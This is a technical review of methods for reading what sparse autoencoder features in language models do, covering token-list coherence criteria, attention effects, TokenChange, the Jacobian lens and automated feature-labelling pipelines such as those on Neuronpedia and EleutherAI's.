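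Sets can also overlap. Feature 18006 scored high for both past-tense verbs and past participles, which isn't surprising because a word like "pledged" can be either. Telling the two apart would require looking at verbs with distinct forms, such as "began" and "begun".

Bloom and Lin didn't calculate p-values or estimate how many of their high scores would arise by chance, which biologists routinely do when they test thousands of combinations. Some token sets also scored higher than others across most features, so scores can't be compared directly between sets. They kept only the features with the highest skewness, which excluded those with negative skewness, the most likely to suppress a set. Enrichment scores seem useful for finding candidates, but someone still has to look at each one.

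### Measuring how coherent the top tokens are

Liu and Deng's approach needs no library of sets. They started with 23 possible statistics and chose three that were only moderately correlated with one another.

The first measure is the average spelling similarity between pairs of the ten most promoted tokens. For each pair, Liu and Deng count the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one token into the other (the Levenshtein distance), divide by the length of the longer token, and subtract the result from 1. For example, "http" and "https" differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, while "coffee" and "tea" have a similarity of 0.17.

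The second statistic is embedding similarity, the average cosine between the embeddings of the same ten tokens. All ten tokens scored high against the same decoder direction, which by itself makes their embeddings somewhat similar. If each token had a cosine of 0.3 with that direction and the tokens were otherwise unrelated, the average cosine between them would be only 0.3², or 0.09. A much higher average means that the tokens have more in common than their alignment with the feature.

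The third is the entropy of the top 100 tokens. Liu and Deng apply the softmax to their 100 logit weights to get probabilities p_i, and compute

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

The entropy H is 0 if one token gets all the probability and ln 100, or about 4.6, if all 100 tokens get equal shares. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of tokens, which is easier to interpret. An entropy of 0.55 corresponds to about 1.7 tokens, and an entropy of 2.9 to about 18.

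Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if it has high spelling similarity, high embedding similarity and low entropy. They found no natural cutoffs in the data, so they chose a calibration layer about two thirds of the way through each model and used that layer's median for each statistic as the cutoff. They applied these cutoffs to all the other layers in that model.

| Model | Calibration layer | Spelling similarity, at least | Embedding similarity, at least | Entropy, at most | Mean share of features that pass |
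|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 | 24.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 | 20.8% |

The averages combine layers with very different shares. In both Gemma models the share is high in the first layers, falls towards the middle and rises again near the end. In Llama it starts near zero and climbs steadily to more than 50% in the last layer.

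### Why the early layers differ between Gemma and Llama

The rise in the late layers is easy to explain, since features near the output are more directly involved in predicting the next token. It also fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that prediction neurons become more common in the second half of the model. The results for the early layers are harder to explain because Gemma and Llama show opposite patterns.

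Liu and Deng attribute the difference to tied embeddings, which Gemma 2 has and Llama-3.1-8B doesn't. In the first layers, the residual stream is still largely the embedding of the current token, so a feature that recognises "freezer" and related words probably has a decoder direction close to their embeddings. In Gemma these embeddings are also the unembedding vectors, so "freezer" is at the top of the feature's list of promoted tokens. In Llama the unembedding vectors point in other directions, so an equally clear feature gets an unreadable list.

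If this is right, Llama's early features should become readable when the calculation uses the input side instead, and they do. When Liu and Deng paired the encoder with the embedding, using cutoffs from an early layer, Llama's pass rate was very high in the first layers, dropped quickly, and was negligible after the first third of the model. In the Gemma models, the encoder pairing gave much the same U shape as the decoder pairing, with averages of 24.7% and 25.2%.

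(The entropy cutoffs for the encoder pairing are odd. For both Gemma models they are within 0.001 of the maximum, ln 100, so a feature can pass with almost equal probabilities for all 100 tokens. Liu and Deng don't apply the final norm to the encoder directions, and the resulting scores are probably too small for the softmax to separate. For this pairing, the other two criteria are easier to interpret.)

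The tying explanation suggests that many early Gemma features with coherent lists represent the word the model has just read. Their lists still describe the direct effect correctly, because these features do raise that word's logit. But text rarely repeats a word immediately, and later layers can cancel the effect. For an early layer of a tied model, the list is probably safer to read as a description of the input than as a prediction.

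Bloom and Lin found a possible case in GPT-2, which also has tied embeddings. Feature 18206 promotes girls' names and activates on them. It is especially active on the second part of a name that the tokenizer has split, such as the "ole" in "Carole", but doesn't activate on "ole" by itself. Bloom and Lin thought the feature might be assembling the pieces of a name rather than predicting another name, but they couldn't tell because the embedding and unembedding share a matrix.

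*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) gives a further reason to expect readable lists in the early layers of tied models. It compares tied and untied training runs of OLMo-1B. The tied matrix was more similar to the untied run's unembedding matrix than to its embedding matrix, apparently because the signal from the output dominates early in training. The first layers of a tied model therefore work with vectors that training shaped mainly for prediction.

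The tying explanation is plausible, but Liu and Deng tested it on only three models. Gemma and Llama also differ in their training data, vocabularies and SAEs, and the encoder and decoder directions are much less alike in the Llama SAEs. Training SAEs on two models that differ only in tying, such as the pair of OLMo runs, would be a better test.

The question matters because both designs are common in current models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. If tying is the cause, the lists of tokens promoted by early-layer features in the untied models will mostly be unreadable, even when the features themselves are clear.

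### Checking the criteria against a judge and against the model

Liu and Deng tested their criteria in two ways. First, they gave the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct a feature's five most promoted tokens and asked it to judge whether they expressed one coherent meaning. For each model and pairing studied, they tested eight layers, using 1,000 features per layer that passed all three criteria and 1,000 that failed all three. They didn't tell the judge which features had passed.

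They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. With equal numbers of passing and failing features, random answers would agree with the criteria half the time, and kappa is

(agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)

The judge agreed with the criteria on 91.2% of the features from Gemma-2-2B with the decoder pairing, which gives a kappa of 0.82. Kappa averaged 0.83 over all models and pairings and ranged from 0.80 to 0.87.

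These values are high, but the test left out every feature that passed one or two of the criteria. Including these harder cases would probably lower the judge's agreement with the criteria. The judge also read the same tokens that the criteria use, so its agreement supports the claim that the lists are coherent, but not that the features affect the output.

Liu and Deng used ablation to measure how much features affect the logits of their top tokens. They sampled 100 passing features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the text that activated it most, cut the text off where the activation peaked, set the feature to zero, and measured the change in its top token's logit. For comparison, they did the same with a feature that failed all three criteria, was active at the same position, and had a decoder direction whose length was within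 5% of the original feature's.

The passing feature changed the logit more in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the passing features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features. Raising a token's logit by 0.8 multiplies its odds by about 2.2, so even the smallest median for the passing features is a noticeable effect. The largest, 7.1, was in layer 40, the last Gemma layer tested.

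However, this comparison favours the passing features, because Liu and Deng measured both changes on the passing feature's top token. There is no reason to expect an unrelated feature to affect that token much. The KL divergence avoids this problem because it measures how much the probabilities of all tokens changed. Its medians were between 0.016 and 0.38 for the passing features and between 0.0001 and 0.005 for the others.

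In both measurements, Liu and Deng matched the features on the length of their decoder directions but not on how strongly they activated. They measured each passing feature where it was most active in its most activating text, whereas the comparison feature only had to be active there. Some of the gap may therefore come from stronger activations rather than from more coherent tokens. Liu and Deng also report the size of the logit change without its sign, so we can't tell from their figures whether removing a feature made its top token less likely, as the list of promoted tokens would predict. The experiment does show that removing these features usually has a real effect on the tokens at the top of their lists.

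### What the pass rates measure

Liu and Deng's averages depend mostly on the cutoffs, so they don't show that about a quarter of SAE features have a meaningful token profile. At the calibration layer, half of the features pass each criterion by definition, however coherent their tokens are. The share passing all three would be 12.5% if the criteria were unrelated and 50% if they ranked the features identically. For Gemma-2-9B, the average rank correlations between the criteria range from 0.53 to 0.69. If the distributions are roughly normal, these correlations imply a pass rate of 26% to 31% at the calibration layer, close to the reported average of 25.6% for the whole model. A much worse SAE calibrated in the same way could have produced a similar figure.

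Liu and Deng's sensitivity test shows that the averages depend strongly on the cutoffs. Loosening all three cutoffs from the median to the 25th percentile raised the average for each Gemma model to about 50%, while tightening them to the 75th percentile lowered it to about 10%. Llama's average fell from 33% to 7%.

The pattern across layers is more reliable, because the cutoffs stay the same within a model. The ranking of layers by pass rate barely changed over that whole range of cutoffs. For the decoder pairing, its rank correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.95. This supports the claim that Llama's late layers have far more features with coherent lists than its early layers. Llama's pass rates still can't be compared with Gemma's, because Llama features need an embedding similarity of only 0.09 to pass and Gemma-2-9B features need 0.33.

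The criteria also favour some kinds of meaning over others. A list of variants of one word scores well on spelling, and such lists are common partly because vocabularies contain so many variants. Gurnee and colleagues note that a common word often has four tokens, with and without a leading space and with and without a capital letter. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) shows the ten most promoted tokens of four features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the lists consist entirely of forms of a single word. One has forms of "title", including "getTitle" and the German "Titel", and the other two have forms of "abstract" and "expansion". The fourth list starts with "micro" and includes "microscopic" and "minuscule", but also "Milo".

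Broader concepts meet the criterion less easily. The words "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow" have an average spelling similarity of 0.16, which is about the cutoff for Gemma-2-2B and Llama and below the cutoff for Gemma-2-9B. If each word starts with a space, as many tokens do, the average rises to 0.29 and the list passes in all three models. The criterion is therefore lenient enough for some concepts, but whether a list passes can depend on a shared space, which is irrelevant to the concept.

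Liu and Deng's sample of passing features from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B supports this. One feature promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold", which are different words related to one concept. Another promotes "your" in several languages. But a third promotes "Ex", "EXC", "exh" and "eks", which share letters but no obvious meaning.

The entropy criterion may exclude more meaningful features than the spelling criterion does. To pass in Gemma-2-9B, a feature's top 100 tokens must have an effective number of about 1.7 or less, so the feature has to promote one or two tokens far more than the rest. A feature that promotes a thousand "-ing" verbs about equally would fail, and so would one that separates tokens with a leading space from those without. A person can describe the profiles of Bloom and Lin's prediction and partition features in a few words, but many features like them would probably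 not count as "semantic".

A feature that passes all three criteria very likely has a readable list of promoted tokens. Failing them is much weaker evidence, because the feature may promote a large grammatical category or act mainly through later layers, for instance by changing the next layer's attention pattern.

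## Effects that pass through later layers

Logit weights describe only a feature's direct effect. Later layers also take the feature's decoder direction as part of their input, and what they add to the residual stream changes in response. The total effect includes those changes. Let r be the residual stream at the feature's layer without the feature's own contribution, and let F(x) be everything that later layers add when the stream at that point is x. Leaving out the final norm, a feature with activation a changes the logits by

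a · W_U d + W_U (F(r + a·d) − F(r))

The left-hand term is the direct effect. The right-hand term is the indirect effect, which depends on r and therefore on the text.

The indirect effect can reverse the direct one. Suppose the toy model has a later layer with a single neuron that adds (0, −1.5, 0) to the stream for each unit of the feature's activation. The table shows how each logit changes per unit of activation.

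| Token | Direct effect | Effect through the neuron | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| war | 2.2 | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| trade | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| peace | −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The logit weights rank "war" first, but in the complete model the feature makes "war" less likely and raises "peace" the most. A feature that matters can also have logit weights close to zero, if its decoder direction overlaps little with any token's vector but a later layer responds to it strongly.

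### Three routes to the output

A feature can affect the output by activating features in later layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 can answer only by working out an unstated intermediate step, such as "Mars" before answering "red". A feature for Mars would be essential to that answer, but it would directly promote "Mars", which is the wrong word. They also estimated a direction for each token and swapped one country's direction for another's while the model answered questions about the first country. The answer changed to match the new country in 42 of 48 cases.

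A feature can also change which positions attention heads read from. Its effect on the next token then depends on the information at those positions.

A feature can also affect tokens much further ahead. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" to the residual stream throughout a user's message, the model named lightning only later, when its reply reported which thought had been implanted. Measuring only the next token would miss this effect.

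### How features take part in attention

Liu and Deng's second experiment looks at the attention route. For a feature with decoder direction d_i, they apply the norm that precedes the next layer's attention and multiply by a head's query and key matrices:

q_i = W_Q norm(d_i)

k_i = W_K norm(d_i)

The query vector q_i describes how the feature changes what its own position attends to. The key vector k_i describes how it changes the attention that this position receives from later ones. The score between feature i as a query and feature j as a key is

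s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head

where d_head is the number of dimensions in the head. Liu and Deng then apply the softmax to each feature's scores against the whole dictionary, as if every feature were a position competing for attention. They call a feature a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, ten keys receive more than 95% of its attention. A "key hub" is a feature that, in at least one head, receives more than 25% on average from the ten queries that attend to it most.

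| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These shares are hard to interpret. Applying the norm to each decoder direction alone inflates the scores, and larger scores make the softmax more concentrated. Liu and Deng report that their patterns across layers look the same without the norm, but the shares themselves could still be very different. The simulated competition also includes every feature in the dictionary, while only a few hundred might be active in a real text. Liu and Deng suggest that this helps explain Llama's low shares, since its dictionary has 32,768 features and Gemma-2-9B's has 16,384.

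Their interventions are better evidence because they use the model's real attention. For each sampled layer, they took up to 100 query specialists, ran the text that most activated each one, set the feature to zero, and measured how much the attention from that position changed in the relevant head. They did the same with a comparison feature, matched on position and decoder length as before, that wasn't a specialist or hub in any head. The median KL divergence between the attention before and after ranged across layers from 0.010 to 0.246 for the specialists and from 0.00004 to 0.0017 for the comparison features. The specialist had the larger effect in 93% to 100% of pairs.

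Key hubs were tested by keeping the text after the activating token and measuring the average attention from later positions to that token. Removing a hub typically changed this average by about 0.1 percentage points. Because the average covers 50 to 80 later positions, a change of this size could come from a shift of 5 points or more at one of them. The hub had the larger effect in 88% to 98% of pairs, and the median ratio between the two effects was 9 to 37, depending on the layer.

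Here too, Liu and Deng didn't match the pairs on activation strength, and they took both measurements in the head where the specialist or hub had scored highest. Both choices favour the features they had selected. But the gaps are large enough that the weights very probably identify features that change attention. The experiment doesn't measure how these changes affect the text the model writes.

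### Attention across layers, and its relation to readable tokens

Liu and Deng conclude that features take part in attention most in the middle layers. In the Gemma models, their total score is negative in the early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle. In Llama it is negative almost everywhere, but its absolute size also peaks in the middle. They point out that the sign needn't matter, because the softmax depends only on the differences between a query's scores.

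The total is built from each query's average score over all keys, but subtracting that average from all of the query's scores wouldn't change its attention, which undermines the measure. The interventions don't show a peak in the middle layers either. In Gemma-2-9B, the median effect of removing a query specialist was 0.246 at layer 5, about 0.056 at layers 10 and 15, and no more than 0.028 from layer 30 on. The features and their activations differ between layers, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it doesn't support the claim about the middle layers.

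A more convincing pattern appears in both Gemma models, where the number of specialists and hubs rises and falls with a period of two layers. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text, so the features seem to reflect the design of the layer that follows. The pattern is absent in Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't alternate between layer types.

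To relate attention to token coherence, Liu and Deng added up each feature's ten highest attention scores in every head. They then compared features that met their three criteria for a "semantic" token list with features that didn't. In most Gemma layers, features with coherent lists had lower attention scores on average. The two groups overlapped substantially, but features without coherent lists were overrepresented among those with the very highest scores. Llama's layers 12 to 31 showed the same pattern.

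In Llama's first 11 layers, where Liu and Deng defined coherence by the tokens a feature recognises, the relationship could reverse, with coherent features scoring higher. They suggest that passing on information about the current token itself relies heavily on attention. The comparison supports the idea that some features with unreadable lists act mainly through attention, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular feature does, because the groups overlap so much.

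Liu and Deng's analysis covers only the next layer, and they acknowledge that it would miss a feature's effects on heads several layers later. Their scores also measure only where attention goes, not the content that a head copies from one position to another.

### Measuring the total effect with TokenChange

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measure the total effect by running the model. Their method, TokenChange, has four steps:

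1. Take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. Run the model and record every token's logit at every position.
3. Clamp the feature to a chosen value m and run the same prompts again.
4. Average the change in each token's logit over all positions and prompts.

A language model then writes the description from the tokens with the most extreme averages. Because the logits come from complete runs, they include the response of every later layer and any change in the final norm. In the toy model, this method would show that the feature promotes "peace".

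Measuring these effects takes more computation than direct projection. GPT-2 small performs very roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, or about 130 billion for 1,024 tokens, compared with 39 million for a direct projection. That is over 3,000 times as many, but it is still quick for one feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe both methods as requiring substantially less compute than collecting activating text. This is clearly true for describing a single feature. TokenChange's advantage is less certain for a whole dictionary, because each feature needs its own run with the clamp. A dictionary of 32,768 features would require processing about 34 million tokens, while a single pass over a corpus can collect activating text for all of the features.

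TokenChange also depends on the prompts. Random prompts mostly contain text on which the feature wouldn't activate, so the average mixes its usual effects with its effects on text where it is normally inactive. If a feature promotes one token in some contexts and a different one in others, averaging can hide both effects.

Liu and Deng's ablation experiment on token lists avoids this problem. When they removed a feature, the outputs of later layers could change in response, so they too measured a total effect, but on text that activated the feature at its natural strength. However, they used only one text per feature, so the experiment shows little about how the effect varies between contexts.

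Unlike direct projection, clamping also requires choosing an activation value. The direct effect ranks tokens in the same order at any activation, but later layers aren't linear, so the clamping value can change which tokens rank highest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that it is difficult to find a value that has a clear effect without being destructive. High values can push the residual stream into states that never occur on real text, and how later layers respond to those states may reveal little about what the feature normally does.

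Clamping a feature to a very high value m also hides the effects of later layers, so measuring them requires a moderate value. Each layer in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma normalises its input, which limits how much the layer can add to the stream. The clamped feature's own contribution, m·d, has no such limit, and if m is large enough, it far exceeds everything the later layers add. TokenChange then gives the direct effect minus each token's average logit in the normal run, but takes thousands of times as much computation as calculating the direct effect alone.

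### Correcting the projection for later layers

A third option is to estimate the average response of later layers once and reuse it for every feature. For a small activation, the total effect is approximately

a · W_U J d

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each entry of the final stream per small change in each entry of the stream at the feature's layer. Direct projection amounts to assuming that J is the identity matrix, or in other words that later layers don't respond at all.

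The Jacobian differs from text to text, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average it over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens, including the effects on the current position and on all later ones. They call this method the Jacobian lens. Computing the average takes many backward passes through the model, but afterwards producing the corrected list for a feature requires only one extra matrix multiplication.

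The method is closely related to TokenChange. If we clamped a normally inactive feature to a small value at every position, TokenChange would give nearly the same ranking as the averaged Jacobian, apart from differences in the prompts and the final norm. The Jacobian takes much less compute for a whole dictionary and needs no clamping value, but it misses any effect that appears only when the feature is strongly active, as it would be during steering.

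The tuned lens is an older correction. It translates each layer's stream with a learned matrix A and a learned bias c, trained so that the unembedding then reproduces the model's final prediction:

logits = W_U norm(A x + c)

For a feature, the natural equivalent of the tuned lens is W_U A d. The bias drops out because it is the same with and without the feature. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came almost entirely from the bias, and the matrix A contributed almost nothing. If the same is true of other models, using the tuned lens on early features would give almost the same token lists as direct projection.

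The tuned lens is trained to predict the output, so it can rely on anything in the residual stream that correlates with the eventual next token, even if it doesn't cause that token. On the prompt with the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens showed the answer "red" from an early stage and mostly missed "Mars". A token list for a feature should describe what the feature causes, so the averaged Jacobian is the better match.

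Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) used the tuned lens with SAEs to study which layers features are active in, rather than which tokens they promote. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, they trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers. Their findings stayed broadly the same when they applied tuned-lens translations to relax the assumption that every layer represents things in the same way.

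### Does the Jacobian give better token lists?

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, measuring how highly each lens ranked the correct intermediate word. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four. They also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate word from the stream. On the multi-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

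These comparisons used whole activations and directions for single tokens, so they don't show whether the Jacobian gives a better list than W_U d for an SAE feature. The results do suggest where it could help. In the last few layers, the Jacobian is close to the identity, so the two lists should be almost the same. In the middle layers, the lenses often disagree, and the Jacobian lens produces sensible words that the logit lens doesn't. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens is mostly unreadable too, either because those layers contain little that the model could put into words or because the averaged Jacobian doesn't capture it. The correction may therefore not help with the unreadable lists of early features in untied models like Llama-3.1-8B.

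Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to SAE features and used the kurtosis of the resulting scores to find features with a sharply defined token list. One such feature has "limits", "Limit" and "limit" among its top tokens and activates on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1". The model isn't about to write "limit" at those points, so the list seems to reflect a concept the model is using rather than a prediction. They distinguish such features from "motor" features, whose top ten tokens include the actual next token in more than 10% of their strongest activations. Excluding motor features, the share of features with a sharply defined list peaked at about 15% of the dictionary.

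The next MLP layer also responded most strongly to the decoder directions of the features with the sharpest lists. It responded to the directions of features in the bottom half about as much as to random directions. Liu and Deng found, in contrast, that features with coherent lists tend to have lower attention scores. The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the layer, and because a corrected list can be coherent when the direct list isn't.

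An averaged Jacobian also changes what "promoted" means. Because the average includes later positions, a token near the top of the list may be one that the feature makes more likely several words ahead. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested a variant limited to the current position, which is closer to ordinary logit weights, and another that holds attention patterns fixed. Overall results were similar for all variants. Showing the effects on the current and later positions separately would be useful when describing an SAE feature.

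### What a list of tokens can't express

For some features, no list of promoted tokens is a suitable description, however accurately one measures their effects. The features with low kurtosis in Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' SAEs mostly related to syntax and bookkeeping. One activates on the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another on the loop variable in a loop that counts down. Their top tokens under the Jacobian lens were unrelated to these roles.

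For example, a position feature might be active when the current line is 46 characters long. This helps the model predict whether a new line comes next, but the prediction also depends on the width of the page and the length of the next word. The feature might therefore promote a line break in one text and have no effect in another. A list of promoted tokens could include the line break, but not the conditions under which the feature promotes it.

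A feature that directs attention to the last person mentioned would promote "Mary" after a sentence about Mary and "John" after one about John. Its average effect over many texts would be a small boost to each of thousands of names. Even if the list of promoted tokens contained only names, a reader couldn't tell from it that the feature picks the most recent one.

Even when there is a word for what a feature represents, the feature might not promote that word. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in the past tense and asked for the next word. The model used the right tense, but "past" didn't appear among the top tokens of the Jacobian lens. "Past" did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. A feature for the past tense might promote "went" and "said" without promoting "past", so a reader would have to infer the tense from the verbs.

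Concepts that take more than one token are a simpler problem. The Jacobian lens can show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black", which a reader could mistake for the colour. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built an alternative that has directions for about 12,700 whole words, and it recovered "blackmail" in full. However, someone has to choose the words in advance, and each word requires a few hundred runs of the model. The alternative also has some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead to the answer.

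## Turning token lists into written descriptions

Someone looking for a feature to study or steer usually searches by label, not by token list. A language model, called the explainer, writes most of these labels, usually with no information about the feature beyond what is in the prompt. The evidence in the prompt therefore largely determines whether the label describes the text that activates the feature, the feature's effect on the output, or both.

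### MaxAct

Neuronpedia has a feature with the label "the name 'Max' in various contexts". Producing a label like this with MaxAct takes four steps:

1. Run the model over a corpus and record the feature's activation at every token.
2. Pick the passages where the activation is highest, sometimes adding a few with weaker activations.
3. Write out each passage with one token per line, followed by the activation on a scale from 0 to 10.
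4. Give the passages to the explainer and ask what the feature responds to.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues mostly reused Neuronpedia's published labels. To check these labels, they had GPT-4o mini write new ones for 1,080 features, using the five passages that most activated each feature. The two sets were about equally good at predicting what activates a feature.

The format of the evidence can end up in the label. Another label for the "Max" feature, on the same page, ends with "especially with a high activation value", which describes the numbers in the prompt rather than the feature.

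EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found in 2024 that labels based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly were too narrow. Labels based on passages from the whole range of activations were better for identifying text that activated the feature weakly.

### VocabProj

VocabProj replaces the passages with the tokens that have the feature's highest and lowest logit weights. For the "Max" feature, the most promoted tokens include "imus", "imil", "imize", "imal" and " Payne". Most of these can follow "Max", as in "Maximus", "maximize" or the video-game character Max Payne. The most suppressed tokens, such as "GROUND", "cipline" and "keeper", have nothing obvious in common.

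The promoted tokens suggest that the label is too narrow, because "maximize" and "maximal" aren't names. The feature seems to help the model continue anything that starts with "Max". But "Max" isn't among the top ten promoted tokens, so an explainer that saw only those tokens might describe the feature as promoting word fragments that start with "im".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give GPT-4o mini the 50 most promoted and the 50 most suppressed tokens. They describe the tokens as "related to a specific vector" and warn that some may be noise, such as symbols or programming jargon. They then ask for one specific sentence about the vector's meaning or function, based on a theme that the most relevant tokens share. They also tell the model to disregard that the tokens may come from several languages.

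These instructions don't give the model the option of saying that the tokens have no common theme. Geva and colleagues' annotators found concepts even among the top tokens of random vectors, and a language model that has to name a theme will probably do the same. A fluent VocabProj description is therefore weak evidence that the tokens in a feature's list share a theme.

### What the explainer loses without the sign

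The prompt also doesn't distinguish promoted tokens from suppressed ones. For many features this does little harm, because the suppressed tokens are noise and the explainer can ignore them. For others, the missing distinction can reverse the meaning of the description.

Neuronpedia shows one such feature, whose ten most suppressed tokens are all forms of "explain" or "explanation", including the Spanish "explicación". Its most promoted tokens are an odd mixture that includes "Cæsar", "Normdatei" and "JspWriter". An explainer that gets both groups without labels will probably write something like "concepts related to explanation". Someone who amplified the feature to get more explanations would be making those words less likely. (The feature comes from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, but the token list works in the same way.)

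If the most promoted and most suppressed tokens are both meaningful, merging them into one description hides the direction of the effect. For example, Bloom and Lin's feature 2896 promotes titles such as "Mr" and suppresses strongly female tokens. "Words related to gender" would accurately summarize the combined list, but readers couldn't predict from it what happens when they steer with the feature.

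Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this distinction for simplicity. They tried several other prompts without much improvement, but two of those told the explainer not to mention any separation of the tokens into lists. Giving the explainer two lists, marked "promoted" and "suppressed", would be easy and seems well worth testing. TokenChange has the same problem, since its explainer gets the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most.

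### Combining text and tokens

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine the methods in two ways. In one, "Ensemble Raw", the explainer gets all the evidence at once. The prompt for combining MaxAct and VocabProj has an input section with the activating passages and an output section with the tokens. They ask the explainer for one or two sentences about what triggers the feature and what it does once triggered, and for any connection between the two. The prompt includes a worked example in which the feature activates on verbs ending in "-ing" and outputs words about direction or movement.

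"Ensemble Concat" joins the descriptions that each method produces separately, so no explainer sees both kinds of evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried having a language model merge the descriptions into one summary, but this did worse than the other two approaches.

The "Max" feature shows why the order of these steps could matter. An explainer with both the passages and the tokens could work out that "imus" and "imize" continue "Max". If one explainer wrote "the name Max" and another wrote "fragments starting with 'im'", a reader of their joined answers would have to make that connection without the tokens. But joining guarantees that the result includes both findings, while an explainer given a lot of raw data may leave one out.

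### EleutherAI's explainer

EleutherAI's open-source explainer from 2024 starts from text that activates the feature. It marks the activating tokens with delimiters in the text instead of writing a number next to every token. Users can add the activation strengths, a step-by-step reasoning procedure and the feature's most promoted tokens, which EleutherAI calculates as W_U d. One of the reasoning steps is to list the tokens the feature boosts.

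A feature from a Pythia model shows how much promoted tokens can help. It activated on various function words and punctuation marks, in which the explainer found no useful pattern. Its promoted tokens included " her", " she" and " herself", and given these, the explainer concluded that the feature was related to female pronouns.

However, adding information to the prompt didn't significantly improve the scores across many features. EleutherAI reports that the explainer tended to overthink and give vague answers. But the scores measured how well a description identified activating text, so a correct statement about the output couldn't raise them. EleutherAI recognises this problem for the pronoun feature and says such descriptions need a causal test.

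The promoted tokens were optional in this pipeline, so an EleutherAI label may not be based on them. EleutherAI's later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), comes with a code library, Delphi. Anyone using labels made with either version should check which evidence the prompt included.

### Neuronpedia's explainers

Neuronpedia offers several explainers, and many feature pages show which one produced the label. The older *oai_token-act-pair* uses OpenAI's default prompts with tokens and their activations, but not logit weights. In May 2025, Neuronpedia added *np_token-act-pair-logits*, which uses the same format plus the most promoted tokens.

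A month later came a new design, *np_max-act-logits*, an attempt to replicate the explainer behind Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. Its prompt contains four kinds of evidence:

- the token with the highest activation in each passage
- the token that comes right after it
- a window of 24 tokens around it
- the feature's ten most promoted tokens

Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives an example where the promoted tokens changed a feature's label. The older explainer had described the feature, from Gemma-2 2B, as a mixture of locations, political words and code. Its promoted tokens were all cities, and the new label is "cities".

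The tokens after each activation peak are included to identify what Lin calls "say" features, which predict a particular next token. For one feature, the token after the peak was always "8". The older method had labeled this feature "citation numbers", while the new one labeled it "say 8".

However, the tokens that follow a feature's activations show only where the feature is active, not what it does. Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons are most often active just before a token they suppress, so this method could label a neuron "say X" when it makes X less likely. Lin notes that the tokens promoted by the "say 8" feature had nothing to do with the number. The feature may still raise the probability of "8" through later layers, but only an intervention could confirm that.

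Neuronpedia has since added *np_acts-logits-general*, which has fewer instructions and relies more on the explainer's ability. Its settings specify the same 24-token window, most activating token and ten promoted tokens. Neuronpedia has published one answer in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite returned its reasoning instead of a label. The reasoning lists the same four kinds of evidence, with the promoted tokens under the heading "TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS" and no suppressed tokens. It also describes the promoted tokens, which came from several scripts, as too diverse to rely on.

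These explainers receive only the tokens a feature promotes, so they avoid confusing them with the tokens it suppresses. For the feature that suppresses forms of "explain", they would receive only its activating text and unrelated tokens such as "Cæsar" and "Normdatei".

Neuronpedia's labels come from both old and new methods. Its label for a Gemma-2 2B feature ("references to the name 'Max'") comes from the older explainer, while its label for a Llama 3.3 70B feature ("introduction or explanation") comes from *np_acts-logits-general*. There is also a version without promoted tokens, *np_max-act*. Researchers who use Neuronpedia labels as input-based descriptions therefore need to specify which explainer produced them.

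### What the methods cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate how many arithmetic operations each method needs to describe every MLP feature in Gemma-2 2B. These features are the model's individual neurons, which number about 240,000. Readers can reproduce each estimate from the sizes of the model and the samples, and doing so shows what the estimate covers.

| Method | Estimated operations | What the figure appears to cover |
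|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | One run over 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, which serves all neurons |
| VocabProj | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | Projecting all 240,000 neurons |
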